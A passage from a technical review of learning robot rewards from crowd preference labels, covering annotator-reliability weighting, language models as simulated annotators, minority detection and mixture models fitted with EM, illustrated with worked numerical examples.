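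The approach also needs many labels because every annotator labels every comparison. With a crowd of 15, 1,000 comparisons require 15,000 labels, and the four-legged walker needed twice as many. Those 15,000 labels could instead cover 15,000 different comparisons, one label each, but the training runs do not include a pooled reward fitted to such a dataset. A later method can estimate annotators' reliability even when they label different comparisons, by fitting reliability and the reward together. All the annotators in Crowd-PrefRL are also simulated, so nobody knows whether the gain would hold when real people make the same mistakes as each other.

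### Finding a minority with a different goal

The theory requires most of the crowd to share a goal, but it also predicts what happens to a minority that does not. Parisi and colleagues analysed a "cartel" of voters who aim at a different set of answers, and Chhan and colleagues apply the idea to people who honestly want something else. Let $c$ be the share of comparisons on which both goals favour the same segment. The covariance between a majority member $i$ and a minority member $j$ is then

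$$q_{ij} = (1-b^2)(2p_i-1)(2c-1)(2\xi_j-1),$$

where $\xi_j$ is how often $j$ answers in line with the minority's own goal. If the goals always favour the same segment, $c$ is 1 and the minority looks like everyone else. If they agree half the time, the covariance is zero. If they usually conflict, it is negative.

When the covariance is negative, the program gives Ben a negative weight and reverses his votes, as Hosseini and colleagues' method can. If most of the crowd are like Ana and every comparison resembles the one with the cup, Ben's weight is −0.74 and Ana's is 0.60, so his reversed vote counts for more than hers. A majority vote would have counted Ben's vote for B.

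A smaller group can decide the merged labels if its members follow their shared goal more consistently. When $c$ is one half, the leading eigenvector follows the group with the larger sum of $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is each person's accuracy measured against their own group's goal. Eleven people who follow their goal 70% of the time have a sum of 1.76, while four who follow theirs 90% of the time have a sum of 2.56, so the four would decide every label and the eleven would get no weight.

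Chhan and colleagues tested minority detection on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. Eleven annotators rewarded forward speed and four rewarded height. The researchers trained the robot on the average of these two rewards and paused twice to collect labels on 100 pairs of its runs. After 25,000 training steps, faster runs tended to be slightly lower, and the voting weights split into two groups with a boundary near zero. After 100,000 steps, the same runs scored well on both speed and height, so both groups preferred them and their weights no longer separated.

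A repeat of the test used 110 annotators who rewarded speed and 40 who rewarded height. This time a program also chose the number of groups, using a statistical criterion that penalises unnecessary ones. It found two groups at 25,000 steps and one at 100,000. When it merged the labels within each of the two groups found at 25,000 steps, the merged labels had about 1% error for the minority and none for the majority. A designer could then fit a separate reward to each group's merged labels.

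The two results agree with the formula, because training had raised $c$ from about one half to nearly 1. How much people disagree depends on both what they want and which behaviours they see. The hopping robot could move fast and jump high at once, but if a fast path for the cup always passes near the laptop, more training will not make Ana and Ben agree. A designer who looks for minority preferences only by comparing segments from a well-trained policy may miss people who would object if the kitchen were rearranged.

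The robot in this test learned from an average of both known rewards, so its training already took the minority's goal into account. A robot trained on Crowd-PrefRL's merged labels might have learned to ignore height, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would have satisfied both groups. The grouping also relies on a single weight per person. When the two goals agree half the time, careless annotators and a consistent minority both have weights near zero. In theory, also checking the second eigenvector would help separate them, because the minority's entries should be large there and those of careless annotators should stay near zero.

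### Language models as a crowd

*PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) replaces human annotators with language models. Each model receives a description of the task and the simulator's variables, but no clips, and writes a short program that scores a whole segment. Ten separate calls to GPT-4o produced programs that used different criteria and prioritized them differently.

Wang and colleagues merge the scores with Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence that lets each source keep some of its belief undecided. For program $k$, let $a_k$ be A's share of the two scores and $b_k = 1-a_k$ be B's share. The program's beliefs are

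$$u_k = \varphi\,(1-|a_k-b_k|), \qquad m_k(A)=a_k(1-u_k), \qquad m_k(B)=b_k(1-u_k).$$

The undecided part $u_k$ is largest when the scores are equal, and $\varphi$ caps it at 0.3 in the experiments. Two programs' beliefs in A combine as

$$m_{12}(A)=\frac{m_1(A)m_2(A)+m_1(A)u_2+u_1m_2(A)}{1-K}.$$

Here $K = m_1(A)m_2(B)+m_1(B)m_2(A)$ is the conflict between them. The rule discards the conflicting part and scales up the rest. It then adds the remaining programs one at a time. The option with the most belief becomes the label.

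| | A's share of the scores | Belief in A | Belief in B | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Program 2 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Program 3 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Combined | | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.01 |

A majority vote would choose A, but the fused label is B because program 3's margin for B is much larger than the margins for A. The method's main attraction is that it keeps these margins, which a vote discards, until it produces the final label.

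However, a program's confidence depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Scores of 2 and 1 give A a share of 0.67, while 102 and 101 give it 0.502. Negative scores are worse because they can make the formula favour the lower-scoring option. One sample program in the paper subtracts 100 when the walker falls. If a fallen walker scored −99 and an upright one scored 1, the fallen walker would get a share of 1.01, unless the software rescaled the scores first.

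With $\varphi$ at 0.3 and positive scores, the combined label can also never be "equal". Even when a program scores both segments the same, each segment gets 0.35 of the belief and the undecided option gets only 0.3, and combining programs widens that difference. Metcalf and colleagues attributed much of their human crowd's early advantage over a scripted annotator to ties, so ruling out ties may lose something useful.

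In tests on a two-legged walker and a button-pressing arm, policies trained on the fused labels did better than policies trained on a majority vote of the same models. Performance improved as the crowd grew from one model to three and then ten, but hardly changed from ten to 20, as one would expect if additional programs mostly repeated earlier ones. Dempster's rule treats each program as independent evidence, so ten programs that each give A a share of 0.60 produce a combined belief of 92% in A, even if all ten copied the same idea.

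Wang and colleagues also ran a study with ten university students and staff, using a real robot arm that feeds a seated person with a spoon. Participants described how they wanted the robot to move and commented on its behaviour three times during training. The models rewrote their programs after each round of comments. In the final test, participants did not know which policy was running. They rated their satisfaction significantly higher with PrefCLM than with either the original policy or a method that used a single language model. They also rated PrefCLM more personalised than the single-model method.

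This suggests that the whole system can turn spoken comments into motion that people like. But the single-model method also searched for its scoring program differently, so the study doesn't show how much the crowd or the fusion rule contributed. Differences among the crowd's programs also reflected different interpretations of one person's wishes, whereas Ana and Ben want different things.

### Whether models disagree as people do

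Models could stand in for a varied human crowd only if they disagreed on the comparisons that divide people. Research on factual questions gives reason to doubt that they would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

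Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best voter, as with the copying novices. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

Preferences have no correct answers to check against, so research on ambiguous text is closer to the robot case. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders. In the studies with more reliable human labels, the models' average agreement with a person was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on texts that divided other people. Slightly rewording the prompt also changed most models' answers more often on the divisive texts. However, *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) warns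 that models trained to reason towards checkable answers may miss important disagreements between people.

A split among models may therefore be an easy way to find comparisons that deserve several human labels. It is much weaker evidence of how many people would take each side. If seven of ten programs favour the faster path past the laptop, that reflects the priorities the models wrote into code, and a household could easily have more people who agree with Ben than with Ana. To test this directly, researchers could have people and models label the same robot comparisons, then check whether the models split on the same ones as people and in similar proportions.

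## Learning each annotator's reliability together with the reward

Weighted voting needs several people to label the same comparison, which uses up labels that could have covered new behaviour. A shared reward model removes this need because it predicts an answer to every comparison, including those only one person has seen. A program can therefore check each annotator against the predictions instead of against other people. It then gives more weight to annotators who match the predictions, and refits the reward model. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes similar methods in image classification and language processing, where neural networks learn the task and model the annotators at the same time.

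### One coefficient for each annotator

TriTrust-PBRL, the method by Hosseini and colleagues, learns the reliability number described in the first section, here called the coefficient $\alpha_k$. Annotator $k$ chooses segment A over segment B with probability $\sigma(\alpha_k(R(A)-R(B)))$, where the reward $R$ is the same for everyone. Suppose the two segments' rewards differ by 1.4 in each of 100 comparisons, as they do for the cup under Ana's reward. The coefficient that best fits a person's labels then depends on how many of those labels favour the segment with the higher reward.

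| Labels for the higher-scoring segment | Best-fitting coefficient | What the program does with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 2.1 | Trusts them strongly |
| 80 | 0.99 | Treats them much as an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would |
| 67 | 0.51 | Counts them for less |
| 50 | 0 | Ignores them |
| 20 | −0.99 | Reverses them |

This method can assign coefficients to two people even if they labelled entirely different pairs. Only the ratio between the coefficients is meaningful, because doubling every coefficient and halving every reward gives the same predictions. *Relatively Rational* (2024) also learns one reward from several people and estimates their reliability relative to one another.

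For the same reason, the program can't estimate a person's reliability from that person's labels alone. Someone with weights of 8 on speed and 2 on clearance and a coefficient of 0.5 answers exactly as Ana does with weights of 4 and 1 and a coefficient of 1. The program can measure reliability only by assuming that people share a reward.

The comparisons also have to connect the annotators. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the labels determine the reward and the coefficients, apart from scale, sign and an added constant, if a chain of shared comparisons links every annotator to every other. In their robot experiments, each annotator labels separate pairs, so this condition isn't met and only the shared reward network links the annotators. Fitting one person's labels changes the network's scores for segments that other people labelled.

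That link can fail if, for example, one annotator sees only pairs with equal clearance and another sees only pairs with equal speed. The first annotator's labels then determine only the product of their coefficient and the weight on speed, and the second annotator's labels determine only the product of their coefficient and the weight on clearance. If the second product is small, the labels don't show whether clearance matters little or the second annotator was careless. Assigning pairs at random makes this unlikely, and having everyone answer a few of the same comparisons is safer still.

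### How training moves the coefficients

Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss. Write $\Delta R$ for $R(A)-R(B)$, with $y=1$ if the annotator chose A and 0 if they chose B. The slope of the loss for one annotator's coefficient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_k} = \sum \big[\sigma(\alpha_k \Delta R) - y\big]\,\Delta R,$$

summed over that person's comparisons. Each term is the prediction error multiplied by the reward gap, and training lowers the coefficient when the total is positive.

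Suppose an annotator's coefficient is 1 and, in each comparison, A's reward is 1.4 higher than B's. A label for A contributes −0.28 to the slope of the loss, which raises the coefficient slightly, and a label for B contributes +1.12, which lowers it a lot. Ana chooses A 80% of the time, so the two effects cancel and her coefficient stays at 1. Someone who presses random keys has an average slope of +0.42, so their coefficient falls until it reaches zero, where the average slope is also zero. Ben chooses A only 13% of the time, so his average slope is still positive at zero and his coefficient keeps falling, to about −1.4.

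This arithmetic assumes a fixed reward. In training, the reward changes along with the coefficients, and each update uses a small random batch of labels, so Hosseini and colleagues rely on experiments to show that the coefficients separate.

### Normalisation and a loss in two parts

The method starts every coefficient at 0.01. A label's effect on the reward is proportional to its annotator's coefficient, so at that value the reward would hardly learn. Later the opposite problem appears, since a very consistent annotator's coefficient can grow without limit until a few of that person's labels dominate. Hosseini and colleagues therefore replace each coefficient in the formula with

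$$\bar\alpha_k = \frac{\tanh(\alpha_k)}{\max_j |\tanh(\alpha_j)|}.$$

The tanh function keeps values between −1 and 1, and the division then scales them so that the largest has a magnitude of exactly 1. Every annotator starts at 1, so the first update is an ordinary fit to the pooled data.

A random annotator still has too much influence while their coefficient is shrinking. The method therefore also multiplies each person's part of the reward's loss by a weight $w_k$, which is proportional to $|\tanh(\alpha_k)|$ and averages 1 across annotators. With four annotators, this might give:

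| Raw coefficient | Normalised coefficient | Weight | Push on the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| −1.0 | −0.79 | 1.12 | −0.88 |

For labels with the same prediction error, the push is the product of the two middle columns. The weight reduces the third annotator's push from 10% of the first annotator's to about 1%. The fourth annotator's push stays strong, but its sign is reversed.

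If training could adjust these weights directly, it could lower the loss by shrinking the weight of anyone whose labels are hard to predict. The method prevents this by splitting the loss into two parts. With $\ell$ for the cross-entropy loss on one label, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \text{mean}\big[w_k\,\ell(\bar\alpha_k \Delta R)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_A = \text{mean}\big[\ell(\bar\alpha_k \Delta R)\big].$$

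The program uses $\mathcal{L}_R$ to update only the reward, treating the coefficients and weights as constants. It uses $\mathcal{L}_A$ to update only the coefficients, treating the reward gaps as constants.

Hosseini and colleagues tested these parts on a simulated two-legged walker, with two reliable annotators, two who answered at random and one adversarial annotator who consistently preferred the worse segment. The full method reached a return (total reward) of about 950. Without the weights, it levelled off at around 550 because the random annotators kept influencing the reward.

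### Two opposite rewards that fit equally well

The predictions depend only on the product of an annotator's reliability coefficient and the difference in reward, so reversing the signs of the reward and every coefficient leaves them unchanged. For example, a reward with three reliable annotators and one adversary fits the labels exactly as well as the opposite reward with one reliable annotator and three adversaries. But a policy trained on the wrong reward would learn the behaviour that people like least.

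In TriTrust-PBRL, the starting point determines the direction of the learned reward. The last layer of the reward network is set to zero, so every segment begins with the same score and all annotators count equally in the first update. If reliable annotators choose the better segment 80% of the time and adversarial ones 20%, a group of three reliable annotators and one adversary favours the better segment in 65% of labels, and the reward moves in the right direction. With one reliable annotator and three adversaries, that share falls to 35% and the reward moves in the wrong direction. The coefficients then reinforce whichever direction the reward has taken.

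To test this without a robot, Hosseini and colleagues generated 500 artificial trajectories with a known reward. Each of four annotators labelled 256 pairs that no other annotator saw. The table shows how often, over 200 runs, the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one, which was their criterion for learning the right direction.

| Annotators | Reward starts at zero | Large random starting reward |
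|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

Hosseini and colleagues say the large random start fails because it favours an arbitrary direction, which the coefficients then lock in. If that were the full explanation, about half the runs would succeed, but only 18% and 36% did. A modest random start did little harm. With typical starting gaps of up to 0.5, roughly what an ordinary network produces, at least 92% of runs went the right way in every mixture they tested where reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones.

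They also tested all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and adversarial annotators in a group of ten. Starting from zero, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones. It did about as well as chance when the two were equal in number, and learned the reversed reward when adversarial annotators outnumbered reliable ones. Random annotators had little effect except near a tie.

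A majority rule should produce the 0% in the table, since nothing in the labels shows that the majority is wrong. A few comparisons with answers the designer already trusts could show whether the majority is right, and Hosseini and colleagues suggest such outside anchors as future work.

### Policies trained with an adversary in the crowd

Hosseini and colleagues then added the method to PEBBLE and trained policies with four scripted annotators, who again labelled separate pairs. Three were reliable, and the fourth was either adversarial or random. They compared it with methods including RIME (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which looks for individual labels that are probably wrong without using the annotators' identities. They averaged the results over ten runs.

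With an adversary, TriTrust-PBRL swept an object into a hole about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a policy trained on the true reward. RIME succeeded roughly half as often as TriTrust-PBRL, and plain PEBBLE almost never did. On the running cheetah, TriTrust-PBRL's return was about 800, while no other preference-based method exceeded 570. TriTrust-PBRL also kept a high success rate at opening a door, while PEBBLE's fell sharply.

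TriTrust-PBRL's advantage was smaller when the fourth annotator answered at random. In that setting, every method learned something on the sweeping task, and RIME led early in training before TriTrust-PBRL overtook it.

A method that ignores who gave each label can discard useful information and make the reward overconfident. Suppose the reward model gives segment A an 80% chance of being preferred, and a filter drops every label to which the model gives less than a 25% chance. The filter removes all labels for the other segment, including Ana's occasional errors and most of the adversary's labels, but keeps the adversary's labels for A. A reward fitted to the remaining labels becomes overconfident because they all favor A. The filter also discards the information in the adversary's consistent reversals. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME was not designed for people who reverse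 their answers, so the tests with an adversary are weak evidence of how it would handle an ordinary careless crowd.

A consistent adversary can be more useful than a random annotator, because a program can reverse the adversary's labels. On the two-legged walker, Hosseini and colleagues compared crowds that differed only in whether one member was adversarial or random. With 500 labels from two reliable annotators, two random ones and one adversary, the return was 533. Replacing the adversary with a third random annotator lowered it to 263. The crowd with the adversary did better in three of four such pairs, and the average advantage across all four was 98 points. This difference had nearly disappeared by 3,000 labels. When adversaries dominated the crowd, extra labels did not improve the return as they did for other crowds.

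Filtering individual labels also works less well when people honestly differ. *PrefMoE* increased the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the total number of labels fixed, and a method with a filter for wrong labels did notably worse as the crowd grew. The paper attributes this to the filter being designed to detect corrupted labels, whereas a larger crowd brings systematic differences in preference.

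### Reliability that changes from one comparison to the next

A single coefficient treats a person as equally reliable on every kind of comparison. Zhang and Kashima (2021), in *Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds*, relax this assumption, starting from an older model called Crowd-BT. It gives each annotator a probability $q_k$ of following the shared preference instead of reversing it:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = q_k\,\sigma(\Delta R) + (1-q_k)\,\sigma(-\Delta R).$$

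$q_k$ suits an annotator who sometimes presses the wrong key, whereas the coefficient suits one who finds close comparisons hard. An annotator with a coefficient of 0.5 chooses A on the cup comparison 67% of the time, and a $q_k$ of 0.78 predicts the same rate. On a comparison with a gap of 5, the coefficient predicts that she will choose the better segment 92% of the time, while $q_k$ predicts 77%.

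Hosseini and colleagues tried the second formula in their walker test. Training was slower, levelled off at a return of about 850 instead of 950, and became unstable towards the end. Both formulas can represent those scripted annotators exactly, so the difference probably came from how training proceeded.

Zhang and Kashima's model, Deep Crowd-BT, estimates a separate probability that each label is correct. A small network calculates this from who gave the label, how other people labelled the same comparison, and what the current reward model predicts. The last two inputs help when each person gives few labels. In their experiment nobody labelled more than 20 comparisons, and someone who is right 70% of the time could easily get anywhere from 10 to 18 out of 20 right.

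Training first treats nearly all labels as correct and fits an ordinary reward. It then alternates between improving the reward and the reliability estimates. As with TriTrust-PBRL, the majority sets the direction because the initial fit pools all annotators' labels.

The experiment used 2,500 simulated annotators, with an average accuracy of 70%, and fixed recordings from four Atari games. Deep Crowd-BT gave the best final policies on Seaquest and Enduro. On Breakout and BeamRider, policies trained with a reward fitted to majority votes reached final scores similar to Deep Crowd-BT's but took longer to learn.

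It is less clear whether the model needs all its inputs. On Breakout, removing other people's labels made the policy worse, but removing both those labels and the reward prediction made it slightly better than the full model's. Removing both leaves plain Crowd-BT, which has one number per annotator. On Seaquest, removing other people's labels made little difference, but removing both clearly made the policy worse. Zhang and Kashima suspect that the larger model overfitted on Breakout.

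Each simulated annotator was also equally accurate on every comparison, so there were no changes in reliability for the network to learn. With real people, using the reward's predictions to judge labels could reinforce the reward's errors, since a mistaken reward can make the labels that would correct it look unreliable.

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) studies annotators who know about different things. The coefficient in its formula depends on both the annotator and the two segments being compared. For example, someone in a household who repairs computers might judge the risk to the laptop well but be no better than others at telling whether the arm moves smoothly.

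In one set of experiments, PEBBLE learned from four scripted annotators, each an expert on part of the robot's possible behaviour. On the two-legged walker, the average return was 259 when a random annotator judged each comparison and 890 when the annotator with the most expertise on it did. The average for balancing a pole on a cart rose from 396 to 756, but that difference is less certain because there were five runs with a spread of more than 300 points. No annotator was well suited to some comparisons, because the two segments fell into different annotators' areas. Choosing more similar segments raised the walker's return to 950 but lowered the cart's to 580.

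The program was given each annotator's level of expertise on every comparison, so these results show how much knowing it could help, but not whether a program can learn it. Czempin, Freedman and colleagues (2025) estimated expertise together with a neural reward, according to Hosseini and colleagues, but for one-step decisions rather than long robot motions. They allowed no negative coefficients and used some trusted labels to choose the final model. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets the coefficient vary with the state for a single person and reports limited preliminary results.

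Expertise can also show in how people carry out a task. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) uses a person's actions to estimate both the weights in their reward and a number for how random those actions are. One version scores a fixed list of possible combinations of these values, and the other searches a continuous range. In simulation, joint estimation had errors about a hundred times smaller on average than inference that started from wrong assumptions about the person's preferences and expertise.

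Carreno-Medrano and colleagues define an expert as someone who chooses well by his or her own objective. By that definition, Ben is as much an expert as Ana, but TriTrust-PBRL would count him as reliable only if his labels followed everyone else's reward.

### When a minority looks careless or adversarial

The comparison studies by Hosseini and colleagues, Zhang and Kashima, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman used only simulated annotators and judged them against one true reward. *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states this assumption of a single reward openly, noting that annotators may also have different values but leaving that problem outside its scope. To support modelling differences in reliability, it cites earlier work in which annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time, but different values could also have caused some of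 that disagreement.

Suppose almost everyone in a crowd has Ana's weights, so Ben's few labels hardly affect the shared reward. Let $d$ be the share of his comparisons on which he and the majority prefer different segments, and $p$ the chance that he chooses the one he prefers. His label matches the shared reward with probability

$$a = p(1-d) + (1-p)d.$$

If every comparison has the same reward gap $g$, his best-fitting coefficient is

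$$\alpha = \frac{1}{g}\log\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

This is positive when $d$ is below one half and negative when it is above, no matter how consistently Ben follows his own preference. The middle column of the table uses a gap of 1.4 and $p = 0.8$. The last column uses Ana's and Ben's actual weights. It assumes that every contested comparison is like the one with the cup and that the gap is 3.0 for both of them on the rest.

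| Comparisons on which Ben and the majority differ | Ben's coefficient, equal gaps | Ben's coefficient, clear gaps where they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.33 |
| 75% | −0.44 | −0.05 |
| 100% | −0.99 | −1.36 |

With equal gaps and 20% disagreement, Ben looks like someone who shares Ana's preferences but chooses the better segment only 68% of the time. TriTrust-PBRL's extra weight reduces his influence further, because a label's influence on the reward is proportional to the square of the coefficient. His labels would have only about 30% as much influence as Ana's. This reduction would also apply to the laptop comparisons, where his answers are what a robot in his kitchen most needs to learn from.

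Comparisons on which the two clearly agree partly protect him, because comparisons with large gaps count for more in the fit. In the last column, his coefficient turns negative only when the two differ on more than about 72% of comparisons. A designer who asks mostly about difficult trade-offs is therefore more likely to reverse a minority's labels than one who includes many easy questions.

Once Ben's coefficient is negative, the method reverses all of his labels, including those on which everyone agrees. If he says an upright cup is better than a spilled one, the method counts this as evidence that the spilled cup is better. Enough labels from the majority would outweigh this evidence, but reversing Ben's labels still adds errors that ignoring them would avoid.

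Hosseini and colleagues ran a similar test with three reliable annotators and an adversarial fourth, varying how often the fourth reversed the right answer. The fourth annotator's coefficient was strongly negative when every answer was reversed, near zero at 50%, and mildly positive at 25%. They present this as a sensible response to partial adversaries, and it is if there is one true reward. But an honest person who disagrees with the majority at those rates would get similar coefficients.

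A larger minority can make the learned reward more extreme. Suppose 60% of a crowd have Ana's weights, 40% have Ben's, and every comparison resembles the one with the cup. The pooled reward puts A ahead by only 0.13. With coefficients, the best fit puts A ahead by 1.9, a larger gap than in Ana's own reward. It gives the Ben types a coefficient of −1 and the Ana types 0.74, so it counts a Ben type's choice of B as stronger evidence for A than an Ana type's choice of A. A modest change in recruitment can reverse the result. With an even split, slightly more labels favour B, and the method puts B ahead by 1.9.

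Letting reliability vary by situation can hide the problem. A flexible model could give Ben a coefficient of 1 on comparisons where he agrees with Ana and about −1.4 on the cup comparison. It would predict his labels perfectly while treating his concern for the laptop as a lack of expertise. A coefficient that can take any value for each comparison can reproduce any preference, as long as the shared reward doesn't score the two segments equally, so a good fit is no evidence that the differences are about skill. Requiring coefficients to be zero or above, as Czempin and colleagues do, would stop the program from reversing Ben's labels, but the program could still ignore them wherever he disagrees.

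Carreno-Medrano and colleagues criticise earlier methods for estimating expertise on similar grounds. These methods assume that all experts behave the same way, so they can wrongly classify people as novices because they use a different strategy.

Before reversing anyone's labels, a designer can fit that person's coefficient separately on easy questions, such as whether a spilled cup is worse than an upright one, and on questions that involve a trade-off. Someone who has swapped the two answer keys will have a negative coefficient on both. Ben's coefficient will be positive on the easy questions and negative only on those that trade speed against clearance. Misreading part of the instructions could produce the same pattern, so the designer still has to ask Ben for his reasons. If his preferences do differ from the others', he needs a reward of his own or one shared with people who agree with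 him.

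## Learning one reward for each group of users

If several people share Ben's concern for the laptop, a designer can fit a reward to their labels alone. But nobody knows the groups beforehand. To sort people into groups, the designer needs to know what each group wants, which has to be learned from the labels of its members.

A mixture model treats these as one problem. It assumes that each user belongs to one of $K$ hidden groups, and that everyone in group $k$ answers according to the same reward $R_k$. If $\rho_k$ is the share of people in group $k$, the probability of all the labels from user $i$ is

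$$P(D_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_k L_{ik}, \qquad L_{ik} = \prod_m P(y_{im} \mid R_k).$$

The number $L_{ik}$ is the probability that someone with group $k$'s reward would give exactly the labels $y_{i1}, y_{i2}, \dots$ that user $i$ gave. It is high when that reward explains the user's labels well.

### Sorting people and refitting the rewards

The usual way to fit such a model is expectation–maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The expectation step keeps the rewards fixed and calculates the chance that each user belongs to each group:

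$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\rho_k L_{ik}}{\sum_j \rho_j L_{ij}}.$$

The maximisation step refits each group's reward to everyone's labels, with user $i$'s labels weighted by $\gamma_{ik}$. It also updates the group sizes, and then the cycle starts again.

Suppose Ana, Ben and two other people each answer ten comparisons like the one with the cup. One of the other two has the same weights as Ana, and the other has the same weights as Ben. The program starts with two groups of equal size and a weak guess that the faster segment has a 60% chance of being chosen under reward 1 and a 40% chance under reward 2.

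| | Labels for the faster segment | Chance of group 1, first round | Chance of group 1, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 of 10 | 92% | 99.9% |
| Person with Ana's weights | 7 of 10 | 84% | 99.5% |
| Person with Ben's weights | 2 of 10 | 8% | 0.3% |
| Ben | 1 of 10 | 4% | below 0.1% |

After the first refit, reward 1 scores the faster segment 0.92 higher than the slower one, and reward 2 scores it 1.29 lower. After further rounds, these gaps grow to about 1.1 and −1.7. The true gaps are 1.4 and −1.9; the estimates fall short because there are only 40 labels. A pooled reward fitted to the same labels would have a gap of −0.20.

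The two groups' starting rewards must favour different segments, even if only slightly. If they are identical, everyone has a 50% chance of belonging to each group, both refits give the pooled reward, and further rounds of EM change nothing. Each round makes the recorded labels at least as probable as before, but EM can settle on a poor grouping, so designers usually try several starting points. Zhao and Xia (2019) add in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* that EM is often slow, and that for most versions nobody knows whether the estimates approach the truth as data accumulates.

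Once the program has learned the rewards, it needs little data to assign a new user to a group. If it has Ana's and Ben's true rewards and a user's answers to five comparisons like the cup one, the more probable group is the right one for 94% of people with Ana's weights and 98% of people with Ben's. The groups must tend to answer the comparisons differently. A hundred questions about whether a spilled cup is worse than an upright one would not help, because both groups would give the same answers.

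### What anonymous comparisons leave open

The calculation above requires knowing which labels came from the same person. Without that information, two very different crowds can produce the same data. Suppose half of a crowd has some reward $R$ and the other half has the opposite reward, $-R$. If the first half chooses a segment 80% of the time, the second half chooses it 20% of the time, so the crowd as a whole chooses it 50% of the time. The same happens on every comparison, whatever $R$ is, so the labels look like those of people who press keys at random.

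Such perfect cancellation is rare. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, proved that anonymous comparisons of at least five segments determine two Bradley–Terry groups in all but a vanishingly small part of possible cases. Four segments are too few because their six pairs give only six percentages, while two rewards and a group size involve seven unknown numbers. With five segments there are ten percentages and nine unknowns. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single solution, so the proof needed tools from algebraic geometry to show that there is one.

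The result assumes that the designer knows each percentage exactly. With real data, crowds that are only close to an exception are also hard to tell apart. Shirali and colleagues use this to prove that anonymous labels can't always reveal the ranking by mean reward. They imagine a crowd in which the share of indifferent people grows until the labels split almost evenly on every comparison and any finite dataset looks random.

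Researchers can collect the missing information in several ways. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies whether a split vote reflects lasting differences between people or ties hidden by a forced choice, and it proposes repeating questions and letting people abstain. Researchers can also ask each person to rank three or more segments, which links several choices to the same reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes work that recommends such richer feedback because labels on pairs can mix up the preferences of different subgroups. In the crowd with opposite rewards, a ranking of three segments and its reverse would both be common, whereas people pressing keys at random would produce all six orders equally often.

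### Rankings from two people who want different shelves

Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, built a method for robots on this idea. Their example is an arm that puts a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, so other fruit may fall. The top shelf has some space but usually holds cooked meals, and the bottom shelf has plenty of space but holds toys. People can reasonably disagree about where to put the banana, and a single reward fitted to their answers may suit none of them. Bıyık stresses that learning a nonlinear reward is a different problem. A more flexible function can describe a complicated preference, but it still puts the three shelves in one order.

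The method assumes that a person ranks segments by repeatedly choosing the best one left. This is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. The probability of ranking $n$ segments in the order $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$ is

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \succ \dots \succ x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{R(x_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{n} e^{R(x_j)}}.$$

A single ranking can be much stronger evidence of which reward a person has than a single comparison. If someone prefers segment A to segment B, the odds are about 6 to 1 that they have Ana's reward rather than Ben's, assuming the two were equally likely beforehand. Suppose the person also ranks segment D, in which the robot carries the cup straight over the laptop. Ana's most likely ranking is A, then D, then B. She gives it with probability 0.38 and Ben with probability 0.007, so the odds that someone who gives this ranking has Ana's reward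 are about 54 to 1.

How many segments each ranking needs is less settled. Myers and colleagues use a theorem that guarantees a unique solution, apart from rare exceptions, when the number of groups is at most $\lfloor (n-2)/2 \rfloor!$, where $n$ is the number of segments in each ranking. Two groups therefore need six segments, and three to six groups need eight. But this condition is only sufficient, so shorter rankings may also be enough. Zhao and Xia prove that rankings of four, which are a good deal easier to keep in mind than rankings of six, guarantee a unique solution for two groups without any exceptions, while pairs alone do not.

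Myers and colleagues deliberately leave out who gave each ranking. They argue that fitting each person separately would use data inefficiently, and that one person may have several preferences, such as a driver who is usually timid but more aggressive when in a hurry. Their model can therefore assign two rankings from the same driver to different groups. However, it discards the evidence that most of a person's answers have something in common, which a designer who stores annotator codes has without extra work.

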